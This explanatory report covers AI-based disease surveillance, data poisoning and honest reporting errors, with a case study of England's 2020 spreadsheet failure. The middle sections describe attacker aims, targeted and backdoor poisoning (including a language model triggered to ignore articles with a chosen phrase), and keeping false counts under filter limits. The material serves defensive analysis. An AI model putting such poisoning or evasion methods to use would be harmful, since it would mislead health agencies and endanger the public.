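# Data poisoning and reporting errors in AI-based disease surveillance

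## How does AI-based disease surveillance work?

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data to detect and track disease in a population. Health agencies rely on it to notice outbreaks, decide where to send tests and vaccines, and judge whether control measures are working. For a long time, epidemiologists did the analysis by reading case counts and deciding whether the week's figure was too high. Models now do part of this work by flagging unusual counts, estimating how many people are currently ill, forecasting cases for the coming weeks, and sifting news reports in many languages.

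"AI" is a loose label for these models. Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, use it for machine learning, probability theory and numerical optimisation. This broad definition suits surveillance, where a simple statistical threshold and a large neural network may do the same task with the same data. Both receive numbers or text that many people and programs have already handled, and have no direct access to patients.

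### From a sick person to an alert

Suppose a man in the United States is diagnosed with salmonella, a bacterial infection of the gut. *How We Conduct Case Surveillance*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, describes two stages in sharing his record. In case reporting, doctors, hospitals and laboratories send the diagnosis to the state or local health department, as state law requires. In case notification, the health department voluntarily sends a de-identified version to CDC.

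The man is the first person who can affect the record. If he stays at home, no record is created. If he sees a doctor, the doctor records what he says about his symptoms, meals and travel, whether or not it is true. The doctor also decides whether to order a test and which diagnosis to enter. The laboratory identifies the bacterium, and a technician may have to interpret the result and type it into a second system. Software can then send the report automatically from the hospital's patient records or the laboratory's records. A wrong setting in that software can hold back every report from a facility.

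Jay Varma, who led infectious disease programmes at New York City's health department, writes in Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful* that many reports still come by fax or phone. However a report arrives, health department staff have to resolve duplicates, correct errors and fill gaps, often by calling the patient or the doctor. They can therefore change more of the record than most others who handle it. They cannot easily detect reports that were never sent. A laboratory that installs new software or loses an experienced employee may stop reporting some cases, and health departments often find out only when somebody reviews the trends and asks why the laboratory has reported none for a quarter.

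The record then goes from the local agency to CDC, where software validates the data and lets the sending agency look for quality problems. These checks catch a missing field or an impossible date far more easily than a plausible wrong number. Analysts then add up the records to make data streams, which are regularly updated series such as Salmonella cases per county per week. Many surveillance models take these streams as input. Each figure in a stream reflects decisions by patients, doctors, technicians, programmers and officials. Nobody can trace those decisions later unless the agencies have kept the data's provenance, a checkable record of where the data came from and who changed it. Finally, an analyst chooses the model and its settings, the model raises an alert, and a person decides whether to act.

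National governments are also part of the reporting chain when an event might threaten other countries. According to CDC, a member state of the World Health Organization (WHO) has 48 hours to assess such an event and, if it judges that a potential international emergency exists, another 24 hours to report it to WHO. Other countries may not be officially informed before then.

### Structured reports and rumours

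The salmonella record belongs to indicator-based surveillance, which uses structured reports such as laboratory results, case counts and admissions. Brazil's *National Guidelines for Public Health Emergency Surveillance* describe its products as summary measures, from counts to proportions and rates. Event-based surveillance starts from unstructured reports such as news, social media and rumours, which staff then verify. These reports need not come from the internet. *Event-based surveillance in the WHO African region* includes reports from health workers and villagers who notice something odd around their clinic or where they live, as well as media monitoring.

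If forty wedding guests fell ill after eating the same chicken, a local news site might report it days before the first laboratory result. An older CDC comparison, *Event-based Surveillance*, explains that event reports can arrive before ill people have sought care but need verification, while indicator reports come later and are usually credible because providers report only cases that meet a set definition. According to *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, eight trained staff at the national disease control agency look for signals every day, filter them against written criteria and verify the rest through official statements, embassies and other governments' contact points.

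Emergency departments record symptoms in a structured form when a patient arrives, before any test has confirmed a disease. The US National Syndromic Surveillance Program gathers de-identified records of this kind from thousands of emergency departments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The CDC placed early bets on AI* (2025).

### What the models do

Models are used for three main tasks in surveillance. One is anomaly detection, in which the model calculates the expected count for a given place and day and raises an alert if the actual count is well above it. One example is *episomer*, a free program from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). According to its documentation, the program collects posts from the social network Bluesky by keyword, estimates which place each post concerns, counts the posts by topic and place, and compares each count with the number expected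 from earlier days. If a count is too high, the program emails staff, who investigate. Users set the false positive rate. If they accept more false alarms, the alert threshold falls and the program detects smaller rises.

AI-based surveillance systems also estimate the current size of an epidemic and forecast its course. A nowcast estimates the current number of cases by correcting for reports that have yet to arrive. If 60% of a week's cases have usually reached the agency by the following Monday, then 120 reports on Monday suggest about 200 cases (120 ÷ 0.6). As the late reports come in, the agency revises its count upwards, a process known as backfill. The nowcast becomes inaccurate if the share of cases reported by Monday changes. If laboratories speed up and 80% of cases arrive by Monday, 200 cases produce 160 reports, and a model that still assumes 60% estimates about 267 cases. Kraemer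 and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which an epidemic appears to be shrinking when only testing or reporting has changed.

Forecasting models estimate future case counts. Some extend the pattern of past counts. Others are mechanistic, and the best-known of these divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and calculates how they move between the groups. Forecasters of influenza and COVID-19 routinely combine several models in an ensemble, which Kraemer and colleagues call standard practice. An ensemble reduces the effect of individual models' errors, but it doesn't correct an error in a data stream that all of them use.

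A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can read a news article and extract the disease, the place, the date and the number of cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried several models on this task in *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models*. Once these details are in a table, other programs can count the article as they would count a laboratory report.

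### Training, retraining and run-time input

During training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past examples. The finished model then uses new data, called run-time input, to produce an answer. If the model stays fixed, a false figure in the run-time input affects only that answer, and correcting the figure and running the model again fixes the error.

Many surveillance models need regular updates because testing habits, reporting speeds and the pathogens themselves change. A team that forecasts every week may also retrain its model every week on the latest counts. The data used for this week's forecast then becomes part of next week's training data, including any errors or tampering.

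Suppose a simple alarm uses the last eight weeks as its baseline and goes off when a new count exceeds their average by more than two standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread). With counts of 8, 10, 12, 9, 11, 10, 8 and 12, the average is 10 and the threshold is about 13. If a laboratory sends one batch several times, the last count might enter the database as 40 instead of 12. The false 40 probably triggers a false alarm that week and then enters the baseline. The average rises to 13.5, the spread grows almost sevenfold, and the threshold jumps to about 35. A real outbreak of 30 cases the following week would not trigger the alarm. The error stays in the calculation until it drops out of the eight-week window or somebody corrects it, and by then the window may contain other errors.

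Designers know that reporting errors can mislead these systems. Episomer gives past outliers less weight when it calculates the expected count, which reduces the effect of a single spike, but a small error that recurs every week will not look like an outlier. Waiting for backfill to finish would also remove many accidental errors, but agencies want the models for their speed, and waiting would sacrifice it.

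In systems that read text, a developer trains the language model and the agency then feeds it articles, so a false article adds a false row to the table without changing the model. But if staff feedback is used for training, a false report that deceives a reviewer can become a training example. Episomer's users can label alerts and train a classifier on their labels, and ECDC's *Internal Procedure on Automated Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence* requires manual review of model outputs, both to validate them and to improve the models.

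### Terms for bad data

The table defines the main ways in which data can go wrong, with an invented example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data corruption | Any departure of recorded data from the truth, whatever its cause | The database shows 50 admissions for a county whose hospitals admitted 70 people |
| Reporting error | Unintentional data corruption, such as lost, late, duplicated or misclassified records | A laboratory's new software sends every positive test twice |
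| Strategic misreporting | False or withheld reports by people or institutions that gain from them, without any break-in | A resort town leaves cholera cases out of its returns during the holiday season |
| Data poisoning | Deliberate corruption of a model's training data, in order to change what the model does | An intruder inflates past counts a little, so that the retrained alarm tolerates a larger outbreak |
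| Input manipulation | False data that reach an already trained model and change one output but not the model | Somebody plants a fake news story, and a text-reading system lists an outbreak that never happened |

Data corruption is the umbrella term for the other four. Which of the four applies depends on intention and timing as much as on the data. Officials in the resort town may never have heard of the forecasting model. They wanted to keep their tourists, not influence the model, so the term is strategic misreporting. This distinction matters a good deal to an investigator, but the missing cases will still shift the model at the next retraining, just as an intruder's deletions would.

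One type of data poisoning creates a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in the input, so ordinary testing may miss it. To judge whether a poisoning attack is plausible, security researchers write a threat model, which describes the attacker's aim, knowledge and access.

### How much of this is in use in 2026

AI is most widely deployed in event-based surveillance. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO-led system that scans publicly available sources for signs of outbreaks, had users in 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks by the end of 2025, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. Version 2.0, which adds AI functions, officially launched on 13 October 2025, according to the EIOS newsletter (EIOS, 2025). Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* lists new features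 including automated signal detection and the transcription and translation of radio broadcasts.

It is harder to establish how much of the daily work the AI does. Before the launch, WHO's *eios collaboration* had planned the advanced AI analysis for later releases. A conference summary by ESCAIDE (2025), the European meeting on applied infectious disease epidemiology, describes EIOS as using several large language models together to turn reports into structured data. People still verify the signals. In Ghana, more than 50 members from health, veterinary, environmental and disaster agencies monitor and check them through the system. They may have to work faster, because in October 2026 WHO (2026) set the goal that by 2030 every country should detect and understand an emerging threat within 24 hours of its appearance.

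In the United States, CDC runs machine learning on the emergency-department data in real time, and some of the teams that submit influenza forecasts to its FluSight project use AI. CDC says the emergency-department system has improved outbreak detection but does not say by how much. It also counted 103 AI uses at the end of 2025, including both outbreak work and tools for office efficiency. Varma writes that most county health departments have no epidemiologists with the skills to nowcast or forecast.

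European practice is more tentative. Episomer is available and in use at ECDC, but it draws only on Bluesky. It replaced a Twitter-based tool after what ECDC describes as changes in access to social media data, so platform owners can also alter a data stream. Epi+, a broader event-based platform, was still being piloted in several member states when ECDC presented it in Luxembourg. In May 2026, ECDC brought together experts to explore how AI could support early detection, according to its *Strengthening public health intelligence through data analytics and artificial intelligence* (2026).

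Other systems are still prototypes. WHO describes its AI-powered pandemic simulator as one. In another, from Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues, a language model classified more than 85,000 news articles from 28 European countries to find animal outbreaks. Official tracking typically picks up these outbreaks about two weeks late. Foundation models for time series, which are very large models pre-trained on data from many fields, were easy to obtain in early 2025, but Kraemer and colleagues found that nobody had yet used them for epidemic forecasting.

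The research literature is a poor guide to the AI systems that agencies run. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) reviewed 67 studies and named data quality and bias among the main obstacles. Most of those studies are reviews, proposals or model-building exercises. The review also used only one search engine, and its screening figures are inconsistent, since excluding 223 of 297 records leaves 74 studies, not 67. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, 2026) searched for AI in working use and found eight reports among 5,400 records. That search covered settings relevant to high-income countries and excluded outbreaks, so it shows how little agencies have published about AI in their routine work, but not how well outbreak systems perform.

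## Who or what could corrupt the data, and to what end?

If forty measles cases are missing from a county's weekly count, the total alone does not show why. A software update may have blocked one hospital's reports. The hospital's managers may have held the reports back to avoid bad publicity, or an intruder may have deleted them from the health department's database. The cause determines where the people repairing the data must look and what they should expect the following week.

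### Error, self-interest and attack

The faulty update is a reporting error, and the managers who hold back reports are engaged in strategic misreporting. The intruder is a hostile attacker who wants to mislead or harm the surveillance system or the people who depend on it.

Individual patients might falsify what they report to avoid stigma or obtain sick leave, according to *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The survey also notes that people with a motive can work with people who have access. An insurer may have a lot to gain from a changed prediction but little access to the model, so it is more likely to need an accomplice.

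Some cases, such as ransomware attacks, are harder to classify. Gangs that lock an organisation's computers and demand payment are hostile, but they can interrupt disease reporting without caring about case counts, as in the 2021 attack on Maryland's health department.

### Who has access, and at what stage

What a person can corrupt depends on where they meet the data. The table follows the data from collection to use, with invented examples.

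| Stage | Who has access | An accident | A deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Patients, clinicians, members of the public who report illness | A nurse picks the wrong diagnosis from a menu | A farmer hides sick poultry from an inspector |
| Transmission | Hospital and laboratory staff, software suppliers, intruders | A program drops every report that lacks a postcode | A clinic manager delays reports until an inspection is over |
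| Storage | Database administrators, officials, intruders | A restored backup overwrites a week of corrections | An official removes an embarrassing series |
| Training | Model developers, suppliers of data or ready-made models, intruders | A developer trains a model on counts that are still incomplete | An insider changes past counts before the model is retrained |
| Run time | Anyone who supplies the latest data | An analyst loads last month's file | Somebody posts invented reports of illness |

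Chang and colleagues asked 106 US healthcare workers how feasible it would be for different groups to reach or alter the data that train a medical AI system. The average scores were 5.14 for cybercriminals, 4.92 for cloud companies that host the models, 4.78 for healthcare practitioners and 2.19 for patients. These are opinions about healthcare AI in general, and few respondents reported any use of AI in epidemiology. Still, they are a sensible reason to look first at people who already have accounts, contracts or technical skills.

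The low score for patients does not apply to event-based surveillance, because anyone with a Bluesky account can write a post that ECDC's episomer may count, and anyone with a website can publish a false news story. *AI Product Security* (2023), a primer for software developers, rates the risk of poisoning higher where developers have little control over data collection, as in crowdsourcing. *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, warns that planted messages could easily sway or reverse predictions based on social media. However, a planted message is data poisoning only if the system later learns from it; otherwise it is input manipulation.

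Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning is often easier than a conventional cyberattack because the attacker may not have to break in, only leave false material where future systems will collect it. The argument is strong for systems that read the open web but much weaker for laboratory results, which usually pass between organisations that know each other. An outsider would normally need a stolen account or an insider's help to change those results.

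An agency that downloads a ready-made language model usually cannot inspect all the text it was trained on. Chang and colleagues suggest that researchers who build such models, or the datasets behind them, may be in the best position to compromise them, since any fault passes to everyone who uses them.

Government agencies that supply surveillance data can also remove or alter it. Global Biodefense's *Federal Health Data Takes Biggest Hit* (2026) reported on a tracker of nearly 400 datasets that the Trump administration had purged. Of the deleted or altered records, 40% affected public health surveillance. The tracker does not show that anyone falsified a case count, but a forecasting team that relied on a deleted series has lost that data, whatever the reason for the deletion.

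A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three levels of knowledge in the 2025 edition of its standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send the model queries and see its answers. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. Public health agencies often publish their counts, and sometimes their software, so an outsider may understand a surveillance system quite well but be unable to change its data.

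### What a hostile attacker might want

The literature describes four main aims: hiding an outbreak, raising a false alarm, creating confusion about an outbreak's origin and destroying trust in surveillance. All four appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano, 2025), a US National Defense University essay on how AI could support or undermine the treaty that bans biological weapons.

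To hide an outbreak, an attacker would have to keep the counts looking normal. That is difficult to sustain, because ill people keep arriving at clinics and their doctors talk to each other. Even if the attacker suppressed the emergency-department figures, laboratory reports, local news and worried relatives could still reveal the outbreak. But the attacker may need only a delay, and a few days matter a great deal when a disease is spreading quickly.

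Causing a false alarm could be easier than hiding an outbreak, since one convincing signal may be enough to start an investigation. Hershkovitz calls these two aims "cry wolf" and "hide the wolf". DiEuliis and colleagues suggest that an attacker might raise a false alarm to set institutions against each other, create public mistrust, waste time and money, or draw attention away from something else. Human verification limits the damage, because staff can phone the hospital to check whether the cases are real, but the check still takes hours of their time. If false alarms become frequent, staff may also raise the alert threshold or take alerts less seriously, which makes a later outbreak easier to miss.

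An attacker who wants to confuse the origin of an outbreak can leave the total number of cases correct and change the dates, places or genetic records instead. In one experiment that Chang and colleagues describe, researchers changed two or three letters in the recorded genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Pangolin, the standard program for sorting these viruses into related groups, then put the virus in the wrong group. Epidemiologists use the groups to follow how a virus spreads, so a wrong assignment could mislead them about its path. DiEuliis and colleagues also imagine a government using fabricated surveillance evidence to accuse a rival of breaking the biological weapons treaty. That government would be trying to deceive diplomats and the public, and might not care what any model predicts.

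Someone who wants to destroy trust in the data may want the tampering to be discovered, whereas someone hiding an outbreak needs it to stay secret. One proven false record could make people doubt thousands of good ones, and a false claim of tampering might do the same, even if the person making it has no access to the data. An agency with good provenance records could at least check such a claim and show people the result.

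### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

The aims describe what an attacker wants to happen in the world. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by what it does to the model.

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse at everything. NIST calls it availability poisoning, because a model that people can no longer rely on is effectively unavailable. In 2008, researchers poisoned the training data of a spam filter so that it wrongly blocked more legitimate email. A surveillance model poisoned this way might give poor forecasts for every county, which would suit an attacker who wanted to discredit it. Vassilev and colleagues note that the damage is so large that the usual performance measures normally reveal it.

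Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers for a few chosen cases and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker might want a model to underestimate influenza in one city. Suppose a model forecasts cases for 3,000 counties with an average error of 10%, and poisoning raises the error in one county to 100%. The average across all counties rises only to 10.03%. A team that checks only the national average would not notice that the forecast for that county is useless.

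A related form of poisoning affects a whole subgroup, such as one age group or region. Vassilev and colleagues cite a mathematical result that sets limits on defence against it, and describe targeted poisoning in general as notoriously hard to prevent. They say that most methods for changing individual answers have been tried only on images, so the threat to a table of weekly counts is less certain.

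A backdoor stays hidden until a chosen pattern appears in the input. For example, a language model might extract outbreak details correctly from most articles but mark any article containing a particular phrase as irrelevant. The attacker must influence the training data and also get the pattern into the later input. This makes a backdoor harder to carry out than other kinds of data poisoning, except perhaps where the system reads public text and anyone can supply the input. Research on backdoors began with images and has since spread to text, audio and malware detection.

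These classes cover changes made through training data. NIST uses separate terms for attacks that alter the model itself ("model poisoning") and for what this report calls input manipulation ("evasion"). The Pangolin experiment was evasion because only the genome record changed, not the program.

One of NIST's examples closely resembles a retrained outbreak alarm. Factories and power plants use detectors that learn what normal sensor readings look like. Because equipment changes with age, engineers often retrain them on recent readings. Researchers have shown how an attacker who can influence those readings could teach a detector to accept abnormal ones and miss a later attack. An outbreak alarm that learns its baseline from recent weeks has the same weakness in principle, though an attacker would have to get false counts into those weeks.

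### Errors do not adapt to a filter

Intent matters to the people defending a model, because an attacker can respond to what they do.

A health department might reject any daily count more than twice the recent average. If a laboratory's faulty software sends every result three times, the filter will reject its count each day until somebody fixes the fault, because the error does not change in response to the rejections. An attacker who learns or guesses the limit, however, can keep false counts below it.

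For the same reason, a filter's past success is a better guide to how it will handle errors than to how it will handle attacks. If it removed 95 of last year's 100 known errors, the department can expect a similar result this year, provided that its laboratories and software stay much the same. But an attacker has good reason to imitate the five errors that got through. Vassilev and colleagues note that many defences have no mathematical guarantee. Developers adopt them because they seem to work, and new attack methods may defeat them. The NIST taxonomy excludes accidental flaws, so an agency that followed it perfectly would still need ordinary quality control.

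People who misreport for their own benefit also adapt, but often more to rewards and inspections than to the details of a filter. A hospital that loses money when it reports infections may report more of them if the penalty is removed, whereas removing the penalty would have no effect on broken software or a foreign intruder. In *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology*, Su, Thomas and colleagues (2026) treat this behaviour as a signalling game, a mathematical model in which one side chooses what to report and the other decides how far to believe it.

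Deliberate tampering is also harder to repair than a software error. A software error is usually resolved once the laboratory has fixed it and resent the results. If an intruder changed the records, correcting them may not be enough, because the intruder may still have access and may have changed others.

The data may not reveal which kind of problem an agency has. *AI Product Security* recommends watching for shifts in training data but warns that this may not distinguish natural change from poisoning. Hershkovitz argues that attackers can exploit the resemblance by causing small, gradual errors that look like a model's ordinary degradation. This is plausible but hard to test, because a lack of visible attacks would fit both successful concealment and no attack.

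### What supports the attack scenarios

DiEuliis and colleagues base their scenarios mostly on reasoning and present no incident, experiment or estimate of likelihood. Their essay, which they label as opinion, is useful as a list of motives.

Hershkovitz goes further and calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Four cases support that statement. In 2016, users manipulated Microsoft's Tay chatbot into misbehaving. Work in 2023 examined the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of images used to train AI. The Russian-linked Pravda network placed misleading material where language models might later absorb it. In a 2018 study, small changes to medical data distorted the doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, that a model recommended. These cases are good evidence that poisoning can affect AI systems, but none involved disease surveillance, and the warfarin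 case was an experiment. For surveillance itself, the memorandum relies on reviews of public health technology and on research on poisoning in other systems.

*The Data Is the Target* (Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, 2026), published by Lawfare, argues that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy, with potentially serious consequences for civilian data. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the website of the Lieber Institute, a West Point research centre, openly recommends that the United States poison its adversaries' AI systems. The post shows that the idea has supporters, and other countries may have them too, but it is not evidence that any state has poisoned a health agency's model.

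Other experts have given the danger less attention. The chapter on AI for biosecurity in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes how AI can help detect outbreaks and how people might misuse biological design tools, but does not discuss poisoned surveillance data.

Security researchers, too, have mostly worked on other problems. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) observed that poisoning research had concentrated on models that sort things into categories, although models that predict numbers help to set medicine doses. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) found that attacks on forecasts of changing quantities had received little attention. Outbreak forecasts are of this kind.

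Chang and colleagues surveyed 109 papers that tested attacks or defences on healthcare data, and found far more work on medical imaging than on epidemiology. About 36% of the papers concerned diagnosis from images, while 2% concerned predicting an individual's risk of disease. For epidemiology, their table of attacks lists only the Pangolin experiment, which involved neither poisoning nor a backdoor. Their table of 35 defences also has one entry for epidemiology, which protects the privacy of people's contacts but not the accuracy of the data. The researchers searched selected journals and conferences along with Google Scholar, so they may have missed some work.

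When asked which AI problems worried them, the healthcare workers in the same survey most often chose inaccurate results caused by poor data quality, which can occur without an attacker.

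## What do honest reporting errors do?

Most forms of poor data quality produce a recognisable pattern in a series of counts. Suppose that 100 people test positive in a region every day, that one laboratory handles 30 of them, and that reports normally arrive the same day. The table shows what the health agency's database would contain on Sunday evening after various mishaps.

| What happened | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
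|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The laboratory's reports go missing from Wednesday | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The reports go missing on Wednesday, and staff load the backlog on Saturday | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 190 | 100 |
| Staff load the laboratory's Wednesday file twice | 100 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
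| A wider case definition from Wednesday adds a fifth | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Reporting slows down, so the latest days are incomplete | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 20 |

Lost records leave a dip that resembles the end of an outbreak. If staff load the missing files all at once, the dip is followed by a spike that resembles the start of one. The backlog row still adds up to 700 for the week, so a model that uses weekly totals would be unaffected. But if staff loaded the backlog on the following Monday, the first week would show 550 cases and the next 850, an apparent rise of 55% even though the epidemic had not changed.

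Duplicates can be harder to see than the table suggests, because duplicates that occur every day raise the whole series and leave no bump. In England's COVID-19 contact tracing database, a person who tested positive several times had a separate record for each test, and researchers had to match names, birth dates and health service numbers to remove the extras.

A changed case definition causes a lasting jump or drop in case counts. Each record is correct, so nobody will revise it later, and the error comes from comparing the new counts with the old. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, give the example of a new policy on recording hospitalisations, which could cause a sharp rise that an AI method wrongly flags as an outbreak.

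Records can also be complete but misclassified. The UK Health Security Agency's *Serious Untoward Incident investigation into misreporting of PCR test results* examines how the company Immensa Health Clinic misreported COVID-19 tests. If a laboratory reports infected people as negative, the case count falls as it does when files go missing, but staff have no backlog to find.

How a backlog appears in the data also depends on which date the agency uses. Every case has a specimen date, when the sample was taken, and a report date, when the case entered the published total. A backlog makes a spike on the day it arrives if cases are counted by report date, but fills in earlier days if they are counted by specimen date. For 1 October 2020, the John O'Groat Journal's *What the daily figures on new Covid-19 cases do and don't tell* gave a seven-day average of 8,688 UK cases by specimen date but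 only 6,260 by report date, a gap partly caused by a spreadsheet error.

### The English spreadsheet failure of 2020

In September 2020, commercial laboratories tested swabs from the public and sent the results as plain text lists to Public Health England, then the national public health agency. An automatic process copied the lists into Excel templates and uploaded them to a central system, which supplied the official dashboards and NHS Test and Trace's contact tracers. According to the BBC's *Excel*, the agency's developers had chosen XLS, a file format from 1987 that holds about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so each template held only about 1,400 cases, and the process left out the rest.

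Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases went missing in this way. More cases were lost as the epidemic grew, because only those above the limit disappeared. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) dates 11,968 of them, about three quarters, to the last three days of that period. The Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic* reported that the dashboard showed 6,968 new UK cases on 2 October and omitted another 4,786. This kind of error is a problem for surveillance because it makes growth look slower just when cases are rising fastest.

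Staff discovered the problem on the night of Friday 2 October and had passed all the outstanding cases to the contact tracers by one in the morning. The infected people had received their results on time and been told to isolate, but their contacts had not heard from anyone. On Monday 5 October, the health secretary, Hancock, told Parliament that tracers had reached 51% of the cases (*Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*). The often-quoted figure of 48,000 untraced contacts came from an analysis by the opposition Labour Party, according to Pulse's *Nearly 50k Covid contacts untraced amid PHE 'technical issue'*.

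The published case counts dipped and then spiked, as they do when a backlog is added. England had reported an average of 4,853 cases a day in the week before the discovery. It reported 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October, then averaged 11,814 a day over the following week. The dashboard carried a note that the weekend totals were "artificially high". Hancock said the Chief Medical Officer's assessment of the epidemic had not substantially changed. This is believable because officials also had hospital admissions and estimates from the Office for National Statistics, though the government had an obvious interest in saying so.

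### How much harm did the missing cases do?

The limit affected some parts of England much more than others, apparently by chance. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) used this as a natural experiment, in which an accident divides people or places into groups much as random assignment would.

The government did not publish the location of the late cases, so the two economists inferred it from copies of the official data they had saved on different days. For each of 315 local authority districts, they measured late referrals by taking the final number of cases with specimen dates from 20 to 27 September and subtracting the number already published on 2 October. Their national total was 7,242, less than half the official count of late cases, because they left out the most recent specimen dates, for which some delay was normal.

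They then compared how infections changed in districts with many and few late referrals. In simplified form, their equation is

*cases in a district on a given day = district effect + day effect + b × (late referrals, counted only after the failure) + controls*

The district effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the day effect accounts for whatever happened across England at once. The controls allow districts that started with different levels of infection and testing to follow different trends. The coefficient *b* is then the number of extra cases associated with each late referral. The main estimate was about 0.6 a day, or 25 over six weeks. A stricter version compared 157 pairs of districts with similar epidemics. One pair was Adur, with 6.3 late referrals per 100,000 people, and Watford, with 3.4.

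Across versions of their analysis, Fetzer and Graeber estimated between 126,836 and 185,188 additional infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths. The lower figures amount to 22.5% of all cases and 30.6% of all COVID-19 deaths in the period. Fetzer and Graeber advised against taking the size of these estimates at face value. In the journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), they express the result as 63% fewer subsequent infections for cases that tracers handled properly than for those they initially missed.

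The result depends on the assumption that the late referrals fell at random. A district where infections rose sharply in late September would have had more cases that could be referred late, and would probably have had more infections in October anyway. Fetzer and Graeber found no link between late referrals and earlier case trends or a long list of local characteristics, and they got similar results when they used the share of cases that arrived late instead of the number. They also had to assume that infections in one district did not spread to its neighbours, which is clearly untrue of a contagious disease and which they give as one reason for caution.

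The analysis also assumes that the false numbers did not change people's behavior. People who saw low local counts might have gone out more, and part of the harm would then have come from the dashboard rather than the late phone calls. Fetzer and Graeber added Google's data on people's movements to the analysis, and the estimates hardly changed. However, a comparison between districts could not detect the effect if the low national total made everybody in England a little less careful.

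Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a review of the study from 2021, praised its design but doubted the size of the effect. An infected person had only about three contacts outside the household. For each late referral to cause 25 extra infections, many of those contacts would have had to catch the virus and pass it on, and prompt tracing would have had to prevent nearly all of those infections.

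A later study, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023), followed 15,285 of the delayed cases individually and compared them with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracers typically finished with a delayed case six days after the test, compared with three days for the others. The people most at risk from the delay were the contacts of contacts. Among those outside the household, 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. But most recorded contacts lived in the same household, where isolation does less good. Across all contacts of contacts, the rates were 5.8% and 5.7%. The study found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

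This is hard to reconcile with 1,500 deaths, but the second study could have missed some of the harm. It counted only contacts whom people named. At most eight contacts of contacts died in both groups together, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The backlog also seems to have slowed tracing for everyone, so the comparison group may have been harmed too. Fetzer and Graeber show that the share of contacts reached within 24 hours fell from over 80% to just above 60% and stayed low for three weeks. Findlater and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with the fastest-traced cases, and still found no difference. Several of them worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over Public Health England's role.

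In *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) rated the economists' study moderate in quality and the study of individual records weak. Both scored badly on ruling out other explanations. The delay probably caused some extra infections, but a figure above 100,000 depends on a chain of transmission that nobody found in the individual records.

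Either way, these studies measure harm to the public health response. Contact tracers phoned people too late because they did not have their names sooner. The studies involved no forecast or AI system, so their estimates cannot be used to judge how badly a model would perform on the same data.

### What a changed delay does to a nowcast

The same failure does show how a nowcast could go wrong. Written as a formula, the simple nowcast described earlier is

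*estimated cases = reports received so far ÷ share of cases that has usually arrived by then*

Suppose that 60% of case reports normally arrive within three days. If the agency has 600 reports on the third day, the model estimates 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000 cases. Then a laboratory falls behind, and only 30% of reports arrive within three days. The same 1,000 cases now yield 300 reports, but the model still divides by 0.6 and estimates 500 cases. All 300 reports are correct, and the estimate is wrong only because the model uses an outdated percentage.

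The estimate equals the true number of cases multiplied by the share actually reported and divided by the assumed share. Here the estimate is half the true number (0.3 ÷ 0.6), whatever the size of the epidemic. If cases doubled to 2,000 during the delay, the agency would receive 600 reports and the nowcast would stay at 1,000, so the delay would hide the whole increase.

The English data had a similar drop. Fetzer and Graeber found that laboratories and the agency normally reported 94% to 96% of cases within five days of the test, but only roughly 60% during the failure. A nowcast that divided by 0.95 would have estimated about 630 of every 1,000 cases. This is a calculation from their figures, not a record of what any agency's model did.

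A model can re-estimate the share from recent data, but it needs nearly complete counts, which may take weeks to arrive. By then the delay may be over. If the model has just updated the share to 30% and the laboratory returns to 60%, the next 600 reports produce an estimate of 2,000.

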